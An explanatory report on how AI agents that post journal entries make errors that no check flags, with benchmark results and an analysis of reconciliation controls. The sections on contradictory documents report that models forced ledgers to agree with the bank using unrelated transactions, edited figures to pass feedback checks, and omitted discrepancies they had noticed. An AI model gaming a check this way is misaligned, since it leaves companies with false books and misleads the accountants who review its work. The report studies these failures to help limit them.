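# Limiting undetected errors when AI agents post to financial ledgers

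## Ledgers, the financial close and undetected errors

A general ledger is the complete set of a company's accounts, with a running balance for cash, for what the company owes its suppliers, and for each kind of income, expense and other asset. Bookkeepers change those balances by posting journal entries. At the end of each month they complete, check and lock the books, a routine called the financial close. Owners, lenders and tax authorities then rely on the result. AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools, now do part of this work. They draft and post entries, match payments to invoices and reconcile accounts. Like bookkeepers, they make mistakes, and some of these pass every check and stay in the books.

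### Double entry

In double-entry bookkeeping every event goes into the ledger as equal debits and credits to named accounts. Debits increase assets and expenses; credits increase liabilities, equity and income. Suppose a supplier repairs a machine in March and sends an invoice for $5,000. The journal entry is:

| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs expense | $5,000 | |
| Accounts payable (money owed to suppliers) | | $5,000 |

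When the company pays in April, another entry debits accounts payable by $5,000, which clears the debt, and credits cash by the same amount.

Total debits must equal total credits across the whole ledger. This is an invariant, a relation that must hold if the records are right. Checking it catches the error when a bookkeeper types 5,000 on one side of an entry and 500 on the other. It does not catch 500 typed on both sides instead of 5,000, or 5,000 posted to the wrong expense account, because those entries still balance.

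### A supplier invoice from receipt to close

The repair invoice arrives by email. According to *Agentic ERP*, a post by the Microsoft partner Synoptek, Microsoft's Payables Agent reads incoming supplier invoices and extracts their data. A person or a system then has to decide which supplier, account, group company and date to record in the entry.

An agent reaches the accounting system through a connector, often one that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model access to other software. The model writes a request, and the harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs it and returns the result. DualEntry's *Post a period end accrual from Claude* documents how Anthropic's model Claude posts an entry in DualEntry's accounting system. The system's records refer to accounts and companies by number, so Claude first searches by name to find the numbers. Similar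 names are common among both accounts and companies, so the vendor tells users to confirm the account number themselves and never to accept a near match. Claude then calls a tool that writes the entry to the ledger immediately, with no draft or preview. The software rejects an entry that does not balance or that falls in a locked period. It posts any other entry if the user whose access Claude is using has permission to post it.

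The invoice is now in the payables subledger, which records each supplier and bill in detail. The general ledger carries the total in accounts payable, and that total should match the subledger.

Finance chiefs are warier about the next step, payment. Irina Berkon, chief financial officer (CFO) of the blockchain company Metallicus, argues in CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* that permission to prepare a payment should not include authority to approve and execute one. An accountant can undo a wrong journal entry with an opposite entry, but getting money back from the wrong supplier requires that supplier's cooperation.

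At month-end, the accountant also records accruals, which are estimated entries for goods and services that the company has received but not yet been invoiced for. Anthropic's *close-management*, an open-source set of instructions for Claude, schedules this work for the first business day of the new month, after the accountant confirms that the subledgers have finished processing. The accountant records payroll, cash and transactions between group companies on the same day.

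skills.sh's *accrual schedule*, a copy of another Anthropic instruction file, defines an accrual as the period's share of the full cost minus whatever the company has already booked. If an audit costs $73,000 a year, or $200 a day, the share for March's 31 days is $6,200. If the auditor has already billed $1,200 for March and the company has posted that bill, the accrual is $5,000. An agent that overlooks the bill will post $6,200 instead. That entry will still balance, and the calculation of March's share will be correct.

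On 1 April a reversal cancels the accrual, so that posting the auditor's invoice does not record the cost twice. DualEntry can create the accrual and its reversal in one operation, but when Claude reads the accrual back, the response omits the reversal. An agent or person who thinks the reversal is missing and posts another one cancels the accrual twice, which makes April's audit expense $5,000 too low. DualEntry warns its users about this mistake.

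Reconciliation is the comparison of a ledger balance with a second record of the same thing, with an explanation for every difference. Smithery's *close management*, a copy of Anthropic's close instructions, orders the remaining tasks by what each one needs:

- bank and subledger reconciliations, once the cash, sales and supplier entries are in;
- reconciliations of all balance-sheet accounts, and of balances between group companies;
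- adjusting entries, and a preliminary trial balance (a list of every account's balance);
- tax, consolidation of the group and draft financial statements.

Software can run some of the comparisons on a schedule. Microsoft's *Account reconciliation* describes a feature that compares the general ledger with the payables, receivables, tax and bank subledgers and lists the exceptions. An optional agent suggests the most likely fix for each exception. When the statements are final, an accountant locks the period.

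### Agents in use in 2026

Pamarco, which makes precision components for printing and packaging, has automated about 40% of its month-end tasks across seven legal entities, according to a Microsoft case study reported by PYMNTS. Its agents check hourly for outstanding tasks, run those whose prerequisites are complete and email the results. Employees handle exceptions and approvals. The 40% is a claim by Microsoft, which sells such agents. It counts tasks and doesn't measure how many entries are wrong.

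Garner Health, which helps businesses with healthcare costs, has nearly 750 employees and four people in accounting. Its CFO, Jake Shuster, told CFO Upside that Claude now produces work ranging from bank reconciliations to the monthly close. He thinks this works only if the accountants can recognise good output. This is the company's own description, and he gave no error rate.

*How I Built AI Agents to Close the Books*, by a finance chief who writes as OnlyCFO, describes an agent that handles prepaid expenses, costs that a company pays in advance and then spreads over later months. The agent reads the ledger through a connector, copies last month's workpaper, adds the new items and produces a file with the journal entry. OnlyCFO reports that this cut two hours of work to about five minutes. The agent does not post the entry to the ledger. One person fixes whatever it flags and checks its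 work, and another signs off.

Other products go further, such as Numeric's close software, in which a user chooses which accruals to book and Claude then posts the entry directly if a ledger connection exists. In *Agents for financial services*, which introduced templates for closing the month and reconciling the general ledger, Anthropic promises that users approve Claude's work before anyone acts on it. The value of that approval depends on what the approver checks. Alyona Mysko, chief executive of the finance-software company Fuelfinance, points out in CFO Upside's *Can AI Keep Its Time-Saving Promise to CFOs?* that a company gains nothing if its staff switch from doing every line to checking every line. She recommends rules that pick out the exceptions, so that a person who once checked 3,000 rows now checks 10. Whether the other 2,990 rows are correct then depends on the agent and the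 rules.

Vendors also use the word "agent" loosely. Microsoft's *Accounting and Financial Operations* applies it to a tool that the company's own finance staff use to post journal entries. Microsoft's *Automated Journal Entry Posting* lists only data and workflow software among the tool's components, with no language model. Microsoft says the tool handles more than 50,000 repetitive entry templates and saves 17,000 hours a year. These figures are evidence that automated posting at scale is ordinary practice, but they are poor evidence about language models.

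Beyond company claims, Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie surveyed 277 accountants and studied task data from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Murray (2025), summarising their study in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that accountants who used AI finished monthly statements 7.5 days sooner than those who did not, and that 62% of respondents worried about errors from AI. Junior staff were more likely than senior staff to accept the software's output unchanged, even when it was marked as uncertain. The same agent with the same warnings can therefore leave more errors in one office than in another, depending on who reviews its output.

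### Silent errors

A silent error is a wrong, missing or duplicate entry that no control has flagged by the time people rely on the books. Timing is part of the definition. If a bank lends on the March accounts and an accountant finds the mistake in May, the error was silent for the purpose that mattered. The $5,000 repair invoice is enough to illustrate the kinds:

| Kind | What the agent does | Effect |
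|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | Records $500 | Expense and debt $4,500 too low |
| Wrong account | Debits machinery, an asset, instead of repairs | Profit $5,000 too high for now |
| Wrong period | Dates the entry 1 April | March profit too high, April profit too low |
| Wrong entity | Posts to a sister company's books | Both companies wrong, group total right |
| Wrong counterparty | Credits a supplier with a similar name | Totals right, but the company may pay the wrong firm |
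| Duplicate | Posts the invoice twice | Expense and debt $5,000 too high, and a possible second payment |
| Omission | Posts nothing | Expense and debt $5,000 too low |
| Right amount, wrong evidence | Attaches another invoice for $5,000 | Balances right, but the record does not support them |

The last kind doesn't affect this month's totals, but an auditor can no longer trace the entry to the event behind it, and the other invoice may now look as though it has already been dealt with.

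Every entry in the table balances, and so would an entry with its debit and credit swapped. DualEntry tells users to look for swapped entries before they let Claude post. Crediting repairs $5,000 instead of debiting it leaves the account $10,000 from its true balance, so the error is twice the amount the ledger shows.

### From a count of errors to an amount of money

How many silent errors to expect follows from a simple identity:

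silent errors = entries × error rate × miss rate

The error rate is the share of entries the agent gets wrong. The miss rate is the share of those errors that the controls together fail to flag. "Entries" must include those the agent should have posted but did not, because a count from the ledger alone leaves out omissions.

Suppose a company's agent posts 10,000 entries in a month, worth $50 million in total. If 2% are wrong and the controls miss 10% of the errors, the controls flag 180 errors and 20 go undetected (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.10). Both percentages are illustrative, and measured error rates vary widely between tasks. Because the two rates are multiplied, halving the miss rate reduces undetected errors as much as halving the error rate does. A company that cannot improve the model can therefore still reduce undetected errors by improving its checks.

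Twenty errors could total $200 at $10 each, or $2 million at $100,000 each. Accountants judge such sums by materiality, the size above which a misstatement could change the decisions of people who use the accounts. For this company the threshold is $500,000, so $200 is negligible and $2 million is four times the threshold. The threshold applies to combined errors as well as single ones, so twenty-five errors of $20,000 in the same direction would reach it. A smaller misstatement can also matter, for example if $10,000 turns a small loss into a profit.

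The total error also depends on how much entry sizes vary, and in most ledgers they do vary. At the average of $5,000 per entry, twenty entries that are wrong in their whole amount would come to about $100,000, a fifth of the threshold. But suppose that 9,900 of the 10,000 entries are for $1,000 each and the other 100 are for $401,000 each, which also adds up to $50 million. If the twenty silent errors fall at random, the expected total is still $100,000, but no month would have that total. In about 82% of months, all twenty errors would fall on small entries and total $20,000. The chance that at least one falls on a large entry is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The chance that two or more do, which is enough to pass $500,000, is a little under 2%.

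Errors are unlikely to be spread randomly across entries. If reviewers concentrate on large entries, most undetected errors will be small. But an agent is more likely to get large entries wrong if they are also unusual, because it has little precedent to follow.

### Three ways to limit the damage

A company can prevent some errors entirely by having its ledger software enforce rules. If the software rejects unbalanced entries, none will be posted, however poor the model or tired the reviewer. This works only for errors that someone can express as a rule. An entry with its debit and credit swapped still balances, and an entry to a plausible but wrong account passes most other rules.

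Where no rule will work, a company can cap the amount an agent posts without approval. Suppose the cap is $1,000 per entry and $400,000 per month. Even if every one of those entries recorded an expense that never happened, the overstatement could not exceed $400,000, which is below the threshold. The company can rely on this limit without knowing the agent's error rate. The cap does not limit understatement, though. An agent that misreads a $90,000 invoice as $900 stays within the cap and leaves $89,100 of debt off the books. The cap also cannot catch an entry the agent fails to post, because there is no amount to check.

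What remains, a company has to measure, and the errors that its controls have flagged are a poor guide. With a miss rate of m, the identity implies that

silent errors = flagged errors × m ÷ (1 − m)

The controls in the example flagged 180 errors. If they miss 10% of all errors, another 20 went undetected, and if they miss half, another 180 did. The finance team sees the same list of 180 in both cases. To tell which case applies, someone has to check unflagged entries against the invoices, contracts and bank records behind them, and search those records for events that never reached the ledger.

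## The errors AI agents make when they keep books

A company needs to know how often its agent gets an entry wrong before it can estimate its silent errors. Published accuracy scores for AI models in accounting range from 1% to 100%. Some of that spread comes from differences between the models, but much of it comes from whether the test scores single entries, whole tasks such as a bank reconciliation, or the complete books at the end of a period.

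An agent's score on one of these measures is a poor predictor of its scores on the others. Suppose an agent records 98% of entries correctly and its errors are independent of one another. It will complete a 20-entry task without a mistake about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), but will almost never complete a month of 10,000 entries without one. The month's totals may still be nearly right if the mistakes are small or offset each other.

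*GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper* (Kurkiewicz, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, describes a small British test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.2 recorded a company's 59 transactions for one quarter. The model made some errors, but the value-added tax (VAT) due came within 7 pence of the figure in the return that people had prepared. Some mistakes don't affect the VAT total, such as putting an expense in the wrong account when the tax treatment is the same.

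### Accuracy per entry

Vendors often test classification, which means choosing the right account for a transaction. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* (2026) reports results on 2,000 transactions from four businesses. An independent panel of accountants decided the right answers under US accounting rules. Digits' own product got 97.8% right. The best general-purpose model got 81%, or 87% with extra instructions and tools. Five general-purpose models scored higher than the outsourced accountants used as the human baseline.

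Digits ran the test and sells the product that won, and its announcement doesn't name the competing models. In an earlier edition of the test, with 17,792 transactions, Digits argued that general models have trouble imitating the decisions of individual accountants in specialised fields. That is plausible, since two companies can correctly treat the same purchase differently, but it is also an argument for buying a specialised product like the one Digits sells.

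For the illustrative company with 10,000 entries a month, an accuracy of 81% would mean 1,900 wrong entries. If its controls missed 10% of them, 190 would stay in the books. At 97.8% accuracy, 220 entries would be wrong and 22 would stay. Both accuracy figures cover only the choice of account. A test that gives the model a finished list of transactions cannot show whether the model would have overlooked an invoice or recorded one twice.

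*Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) requires more of each entry. For each crypto-asset transaction, the model has to produce the complete balanced entry that a real organisation posted, using evidence about the wallet, the counterparty and related transactions. The answers come from seven organisations' ledgers, which makes the test realistic, but those ledgers also contain mistakes. If an organisation's accountant picked the wrong account, a model that picks the same one is marked correct.

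### Accuracy per task

DualEntry's *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) has 101 questions in eight categories, including journal entries, supplier bills, bank reconciliation and month-end close. Each question comes with a list of accounts and just enough context to answer it, and answers are marked right or wrong by fixed rules. Claude Opus 4.7 led the table of 31 May 2026, answering 80 of the 101 questions correctly (79.2%).

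The 21% is not an error rate per entry, because 13 of the questions are multiple choice on accounting concepts and another 13 ask for ratios and similar analysis. The category closest to ledger posting is month-end close, which covers accruals, depreciation and reversals. It has only 12 questions, so one answer changes a model's score there by more than eight points. ERP News, covering the benchmark, saw a gap between performance on single tasks and the execution of a whole process.

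By August DualEntry had tested 42 models. Its marketing manager Jan Abaza reports in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* that Grok 4.5 came first with 84.2%. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 tied one point, or one question, behind. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2%, up from 38.6% in the May table, and Abaza doesn't explain the jump. Since the model has the same name in both editions, DualEntry probably changed the questions, the settings or the tools. Scores from the two editions therefore can't be safely compared, and the rise from 79.2% to 84.2% may not reflect real progress.

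DualEntry also has a commercial interest here, because it sells software with system-level controls. In Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*, its co-founder Santiago Nestares warned that without such controls, errors can cascade through a company's financial reports. The warning may well be right, but a test with 101 separate questions cannot show errors cascading.

A harder test comes from Mercor, which sells expert-written data to AI developers, and Ramp, which sells an AI platform for accountants. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks at 10 simulated companies. The models had to find the evidence themselves in accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. Experts wrote an average of 13.7 criteria for each task. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share, 56.4%.

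Full marks were much rarer. Each model attempted every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts. Muse Spark 1.1 got 21.5% of the tasks fully right at least once, so on at least 18.9% of the tasks it succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. If a company's agent closes one account correctly in a trial, that is weak evidence about what the agent will do next month. Running the agent again and comparing the answers would expose some of these errors, but not all. *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports that 58% of the tasks were never fully solved by any model.

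People find these tasks difficult too. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, hired 12 licensed accountants to do four simplified versions of them for Mercor. The accountants averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in less than ten minutes. This is good evidence that a current model can beat a junior accountant at well-defined work with files. But the accountants had no colleagues to ask and didn't know the company, and one overlooked number could ruin a score.

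Twenty perfect attempts are also consistent with a fairly high failure rate. Even if the attempts were independent, a model that failed one time in ten would complete all 20 correctly about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). And the same Claude Opus 5 scored only 72.3% on DualEntry's questions in August. Its error rate clearly depends on the work and the set-up, so a company cannot look it up in a table of models.

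Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* showed a highest score of 71.5% on full tasks in late November 2026, up from 56.4% in July. Part of the rise is due to changes in the test, which by November had 100 tasks instead of 160 and averaged scores over four attempts instead of three. Mercor still concludes that frontier agents cannot reliably close the books, because the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

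### From documents to a balance sheet

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 710 synthetic records to test whether a model's accounts are correct at the end of a period, which classification and task scores don't measure. Each record covers one invented business for a month, a quarter or a year. It contains invoices, bank statements, contracts and opening balances, along with some documents that look relevant but should not lead to an entry. The model has to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and report the closing balance sheet.

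The documents agree with each other in 480 of the records. In the other 230, the researchers planted a contradiction, and the right response is to flag it and post nothing. People wrote the business scenarios and accounting policies, and a program combined them into records, so the program can also compute the correct entries and balances exactly. A certified accountant reviewed a smaller set of 143 records and rejected none.

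The program scores each balance sheet in two ways. It compares the one that the model reports with the correct one, to the cent. It also replays the model's entries: it applies them to the opening balances, as accounting software would, and checks the balance sheet that results. Tumpati and colleagues found large differences between the two scores on the 480 consistent records:

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Entries submitted, as a share of those expected |
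|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

The best reported score was about 46%. For the last four models in the table, the replayed score was 26 to 41 points higher than the reported one because the models had written entries that led to the right balances and then added them up wrongly. Grok-4.3 has a smaller gap partly because it submitted only 40% of the expected entries. Its totals mostly agreed with the entries it did submit.

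The replayed score matters more for an agent that posts into real accounting software, because the software does the adding. Even on that score, the best model reached the correct balances in only 55% of records. The reported score matters wherever an agent does the sums itself, for example in a reconciliation workpaper or a summary for the CFO.

Both scores are strict, since a record fails whether the missed entry is $10 or $100,000. With a score of 46%, some of the 54% of balance sheets that failed may therefore have had only immaterial errors. Accuracy also fell sharply as records became harder. Gemini 3 Flash reported the right balance sheet for roughly 90% of the easiest records and almost none of the hardest, which combine topics such as foreign currency, leases and deferred tax.

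Tumpati and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as their anchor model, the one on which they ran the full set of experiments. They sorted its errors on the 480 consistent records:

| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Right accounts and amount, wrong documents cited | 3,890 |
| Expected entry missing | 1,033 |
| Extra entry | 584 |
| Wrong amount | 202 |
| Wrong account | 85 |

Wrong accounts look rare in this table, partly because of the scoring method. If an entry has both the wrong account and the wrong documents, the program cannot pair it with the expected entry, so it counts one missing entry and one extra entry. Some of the 1,033 missing entries were therefore posted, but incorrectly. Even if all 584 extra entries were incorrect versions of expected ones, 449 entries would still be missing, more than the wrong amounts and wrong accounts in the table combined. As the previous section explained,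 a cap on the amount an agent may post gives no protection against missing entries.

The test does not cover several kinds of silent error. The main entry score does not include posting dates, so an invoice posted to the wrong month can count as correct. Each record concerns a single business, so the test cannot show whether a model would post to a sister company by mistake. The models also do not have to name a supplier in the entry, so choosing the wrong one is not tested.

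The most common error by far was citing the wrong documents, which leaves every balance right. On the smaller set of 143 records, 52% of the anchor model's entries with the correct accounts and amount had this error. Stronger instructions about citation lowered that share by only 1.4 points, while removing every document except the relevant evidence lowered it by 26.4 points. So the model's main difficulty was telling similar documents apart, and software that gives an agent fewer documents at a time could help. However, the relevant documents were already known in the experiment. A company's software would have to identify them, and could leave out the one that mattered.

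These results come from clean text and invented companies. Real invoices have missing pages, handwriting and inconsistent names, which would probably make the work harder. On the other hand, the researchers ran GPT-5 with low reasoning effort and the other five models with no reasoning. A company can pay for more reasoning, which may prevent some of these errors.

### Contradictory documents and pressure to agree

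One of FinBalance's contradictory records contains a customer invoice with 0% sales tax, justified by an expired exemption certificate. Another document in the record gives a tax rate of 8.25%. An entry for the invoice as written would balance but be wrong, so the agent should stop and report the conflict.

In 1,380 attempts at such records, the six models noticed a contradiction 1,110 times (80%) and identified the right kind 994 times. They raised no flag in the other 270. Tumpati and colleagues found wide differences between types of contradiction. The models correctly identified a bank statement whose closing balance conflicted with its own transactions 98% of the time, but a claim for tax back that the supplier's documents did not support only 23% of the time. Knowledge of tax rules explains only part of this difference. The models correctly identified just 60% of invoices whose subtotal,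 tax and total didn't add up, which takes only arithmetic to check.

An agent can also notice a problem but fail to reflect it in the ledger. Kern and colleagues examined failures by the three leading models on Mercor's tasks and attributed about seven in ten to flawed reasoning, and fewer to failures to find information. In some cases, a model identified a discrepancy early in the work and then omitted or contradicted it in its final journal entry. Someone who reads only the entry would not learn that the model had seen the problem.

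FinBalance tests a natural remedy, checking the agent's figures and sending back any differences, on the set of 143 records. The program replayed a model's entries, compared the result with the balance sheet the model had reported, and sent the model the difference in each section. A message might show that the model had reported current assets of $48,500 while its entries implied $51,300. The messages contained no correct answers, and the model had one chance to revise its work.

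On consistent records, the feedback improved three models' reported balance sheets by 30 to 33 points. On 45 records, Gemini 3 Flash had written entries that led to the right balances but reported the wrong ones. One round of feedback corrected 84% of these cases, while taking the best of three fresh answers corrected 29%.

The same feedback made the models worse at identifying contradictory records. The share of contradictions correctly identified fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash. The set has only 23 contradictory records, so these falls amount to about 12, 4 and 3 records, and Gemini's was not statistically significant. After a second round of feedback, Gemini's loss reached 21.7 points, which was statistically significant, while its balance sheets improved by about 3 more points.

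Tumpati and colleagues attribute the loss to the content of the feedback. A model that had missed a contradiction received a list of differences in its balance sheet, but nothing that prompted it to recheck the documents. It then tried to remove the differences. Each revision could make its figures more consistent with each other while they still relied on an expired certificate.

The same thing can happen with any check that an agent must pass before it can finish. A difference between two figures that should match is evidence of an error. The agent can remove the difference by finding and correcting the cause, or by changing whichever figure is easiest to change. If the harness accepts a difference of zero as success, changing a figure is often the quicker way to pass.

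AccountingBench, which the New York research team Penrose published in July 2025, tested how well popular models could close the books of a real business. Penrose built it from one year of the company's financial records, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*. When the ledger did not match the bank's records, models used unrelated transactions to make up the difference.

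Suppose the example company has paid the $5,000 repair bill from the previous section, but the agent failed to record the payment. The ledger shows $5,000 more cash than the bank does. The agent finds a $5,000 deposit that the company paid to a landlord months ago and records it a second time, instead of recording the repair payment. The ledger's cash balance now matches the bank's, so a reconciliation that compares only the two balances passes.

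| Account | Before the false entry | After the false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $5,000 too high | Correct |
| Accounts payable | $5,000 too high | $5,000 too high |
| Deposits paid | Correct | $5,000 too high |

The ledger still has two wrong accounts, but the difference at the bank that would have led an accountant to the missing payment is gone. The company may now pay the repairer twice, and it may expect the landlord to return money the company never paid.

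Feedback is still worth giving, since the gains on consistent records were large. A harness could ask the agent to look for contradictions before showing it any differences, and could let it finish by reporting a difference it cannot explain. FinBalance did not test either change, but both would at least mean that making the figures agree is no longer the only way to complete the task.

### How errors build up from month to month

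FinBalance gives the model correct opening balances for every record, so a mistake in one record cannot affect the next. A company's agent starts each month from its own closing balances from the month before, so its mistakes can carry over. AccountingBench shows how this can reduce accuracy over a full year of books, from above 95% in the first months to below 85% later.

The fall could have happened even if the models handled each transaction as well as before. If an agent adds errors at a steady rate and nobody removes the old ones, its balances drift further from the truth every month. At 20 silent errors a month, the illustrative company would have up to 240 in its books after a year. Forcing the books to agree with the bank adds to the problem, because each forced match leaves a false entry that later work builds on.

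An agent can also repeat its own mistakes. Accountants usually treat a recurring cost the way they treated it last time, and so do agents. For example, the prepaid-expense agent that OnlyCFO describes starts with a copy of last month's workpaper. Digits reports that general models classify more accurately when they receive more context, such as past transactions, and advertises that its own system gains context with every transaction, correction and close. But when a past entry is wrong, that context supports repeating the error.

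Take the wrong-account error from the previous section, in which the agent records a $5,000 machine repair as new machinery. Suppose the same supplier carries out similar work every month:

- In January the agent meets this supplier for the first time and debits machinery instead of repairs. Nobody flags the entry.
- In February it looks up the supplier's history, finds one invoice recorded as machinery, and does the same.
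- By December it has eleven earlier entries to go by, and all of them agree.

The company has now recorded $60,000 of repairs as assets. It will also have depreciated them, spreading their cost over their expected life. If that life is five years, each false asset adds about $83 a month to expenses, starting the month after the invoice. Depreciation for the year totals $5,500, so profit is $54,500 too high. If the agent treats ten such suppliers this way, the overstatement is $545,000, which is above the company's $500,000 threshold, although no single entry was larger than $5,000.

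Accuracy per entry does not show whether an agent repeats the same errors. Imagine 100 suppliers who each send one invoice a month, and an agent with a 2% chance of choosing the wrong account. If it decides each invoice afresh, it will make about 24 errors in a year's 1,200 invoices, scattered over many suppliers and probably several accounts, and some will offset others. If it decides once per supplier and reuses that choice, it will get about two suppliers wrong, twelve times each. The total is still about 24 errors and the accuracy is still 98%, but each supplier's errors now go to the same wrong account and add up. They are also harder to notice, because a comparison with last month shows nothing unusual.

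One advantage of copying is that catching a mistake in January prevents the agent from repeating it in the next eleven months, so checking the first entry for a new supplier is worth far more than checking the twelfth. If the mistake is found in June, someone has to correct the earlier entries as well as the latest one. The agent may copy the old entries again in July if they stay in the history.

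### Which current models remain untested

The tests that most resemble a real accounting close also used the oldest models. AccountingBench dates from July 2025, several generations of models ago, so its scores are best treated as historical. The newest model in FinBalance is a version of Grok-4.3 from April 2026, and its versions of GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 date from 2025. Neither test covers Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2.

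Some of these models have scores on separate tasks. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon first in accounting with 71.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 70.4%. The margins of error are nearly five points, so the order among the three means little. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 appear in several of Mercor's other rankings but not among the five accounting leaders it displays, so they may have scored lower or not been tested. DualEntry's August edition came too early to include either model.

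Newer models would very likely improve on FinBalance's 46%. It is harder to predict whether they would also stop forcing accounts to agree, because the feedback experiment improved the balance sheets but worsened the detection of contradictions. High scores on separate month-end tasks also don't show how accurate a current model's books would be after twelve consecutive closes.

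## Which errors reconciliation and matching can detect

Each control in a financial close compares a figure in the ledger with a second figure, such as a bank balance, a purchase order or last month's total. An error shows up in the comparison if it changes only one of the two figures, but not if it changes neither or changes both by the same amount.

### Trial balance

A trial balance uses only the ledger. The accountant lists every account that has a balance, with debit balances in one column and credit balances in another, and totals each column. If the totals differ, there is a mistake. OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, teaches two shortcuts for finding it. One is to halve the difference and look for that amount in the wrong column. In its example, the totals are $33,900 and $34,100, and the mistake is a $100 balance on the credit side that should be a debit. The other is to divide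 the difference by nine, because swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine. Typing $5,300 for $3,500 makes one column $1,800 too high, which is nine times $200.

If the ledger software rejects unbalanced entries, total debits and credits in an agent's trial balance will almost always match. Finlay's student revision guide, *Errors & Journal Entries*, lists six kinds of error that leave these totals equal. The first section described five: omissions, wrong amounts, wrong accounts, wrong counterparties, and swapped debits and credits. The sixth is compensating errors, which are separate mistakes that cancel each other out.

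Language models also write entries that balance but are wrong. *How Well Do LLMs Know Double-Entry Accounting?* describes a test in which an engineer at Modern Treasury, a ledger vendor, asked models to design accounts and write transactions for a digital wallet and a payroll platform, then graded the results by hand. In the harder payroll case, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b balanced every transaction but assigned all the employees to the first employer. Three frontier models, since replaced by newer versions, produced 12 sets of transactions. Two sets contained wrong entries, and only one of those failed to balance. The sample is tiny, but it shows that balancing is weak evidence that entries are correct.

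### Bank reconciliation

A bank reconciliation compares the ledger's cash account with the bank's statement. The two rarely agree on the day, because the company knows about some transactions before the bank does, and the bank knows about others first. SPSCC's *LO 8.6 Define the Purpose of a Bank Reconciliation*, adapted from an OpenStax textbook, explains the procedure: adjust each balance for what only the other side has recorded, and check that the results agree. For example:

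| | Bank statement | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on 31 March | $84,960 | $90,000 |
| Customer's deposit, not yet on the statement | +$10,000 | |
| Payment that the supplier has not yet collected | −$5,000 | |
| Bank fee, not yet in the ledger | | −$40 |
| Adjusted balance | $89,960 | $89,960 |

The accountant then posts an entry for the $40 fee. The other two items need no entry, because they should appear on the next statement.

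Bank reconciliation is a strong control over cash because the bank's figure comes from outside the company. It reveals payments and receipts that the agent omitted, duplicated or recorded in the wrong amount. It does not test the other side of the entry, so the balances still agree if the agent records a $5,000 payment correctly in cash but debits the wrong expense account.

The adjustments can hide errors as well. If the agent records a payment that never took place, it looks the same in the reconciliation as a payment that the supplier has not yet collected. The difference shows only over time, because a real payment usually reaches the bank within days or weeks. An accountant should therefore check how long each item has been open, even when the adjusted balances agree.

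Software usually matches individual lines before anyone compares balances. *A Predicate-Based Model for Computation over State Spaces* (2026) writes out a typical rule. A bank line *a* and a ledger record *b* match if

|amount(a) − amount(b)| ≤ τ, and |date(a) − date(b)| ≤ δ, and reference(a) = reference(b)

where τ is the tolerance for amounts and δ the tolerance for dates. The rule accepts every pair that meets the three conditions. If the agent has recorded a payment twice, the one bank line therefore matches both copies. The software needs a further rule that uses each record only once, and then the second copy stays unmatched for someone to investigate.

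Many bank lines do not correspond to a single ledger record. *The resolution gap*, by Mengawade, who runs a reconciliation-software company, gives the example of a merchant that takes $100,000 in card payments, refunds $2,000 and pays $1,500 in fees. The merchant expects $96,500, but the bank receives $95,700 because the card processor has held back $800 as a reserve. If an agent records the deposit as $95,700 of sales, the bank reconciliation shows no difference because the cash amount is correct. But sales after refunds are $2,300 too low, the fees are missing from expenses, and the $800 that the processor still owes is missing from assets, which leaves profit $800 too low.

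### Subledger tie-out and supplier statements

The tie-out compares a control account, the general ledger's single total for all customers or all suppliers, with the sum of the individual balances in the subledger. In an example by Myers, in *How do you control a control account?*, the customers' balances add up to £58,727 but the control account shows £59,227. The £500 difference has several possible causes:

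- someone posted a £250 sale to the wrong side of the customer's account, which doubles its effect;
- a £500 receipt is in the customer's account but missing from the control account;
- a £500 return is in the customer's account twice.

A difference between the totals shows that there is an error but not where it is, so an agent can make the totals agree by changing a correct entry.

Myers also describes an error that the tie-out misses. If a bookkeeper records a customer's discount as a sales return, both the control account and the customer's account fall by the right amount, and the only wrong balances are in accounts that the tie-out does not use. The tie-out also does not check that each amount is in the right customer's account. ACCESS Distance Learning's *Special Journals* points out that the totals can agree even when an amount is in the wrong one, and that the customer often finds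 the error on a bill.

In many systems one entry updates both records, which weakens the tie-out further. The records still agree when the agent misreads or overlooks an invoice. The comparison can still reveal an update that failed halfway, or an entry that someone made directly to the control account.

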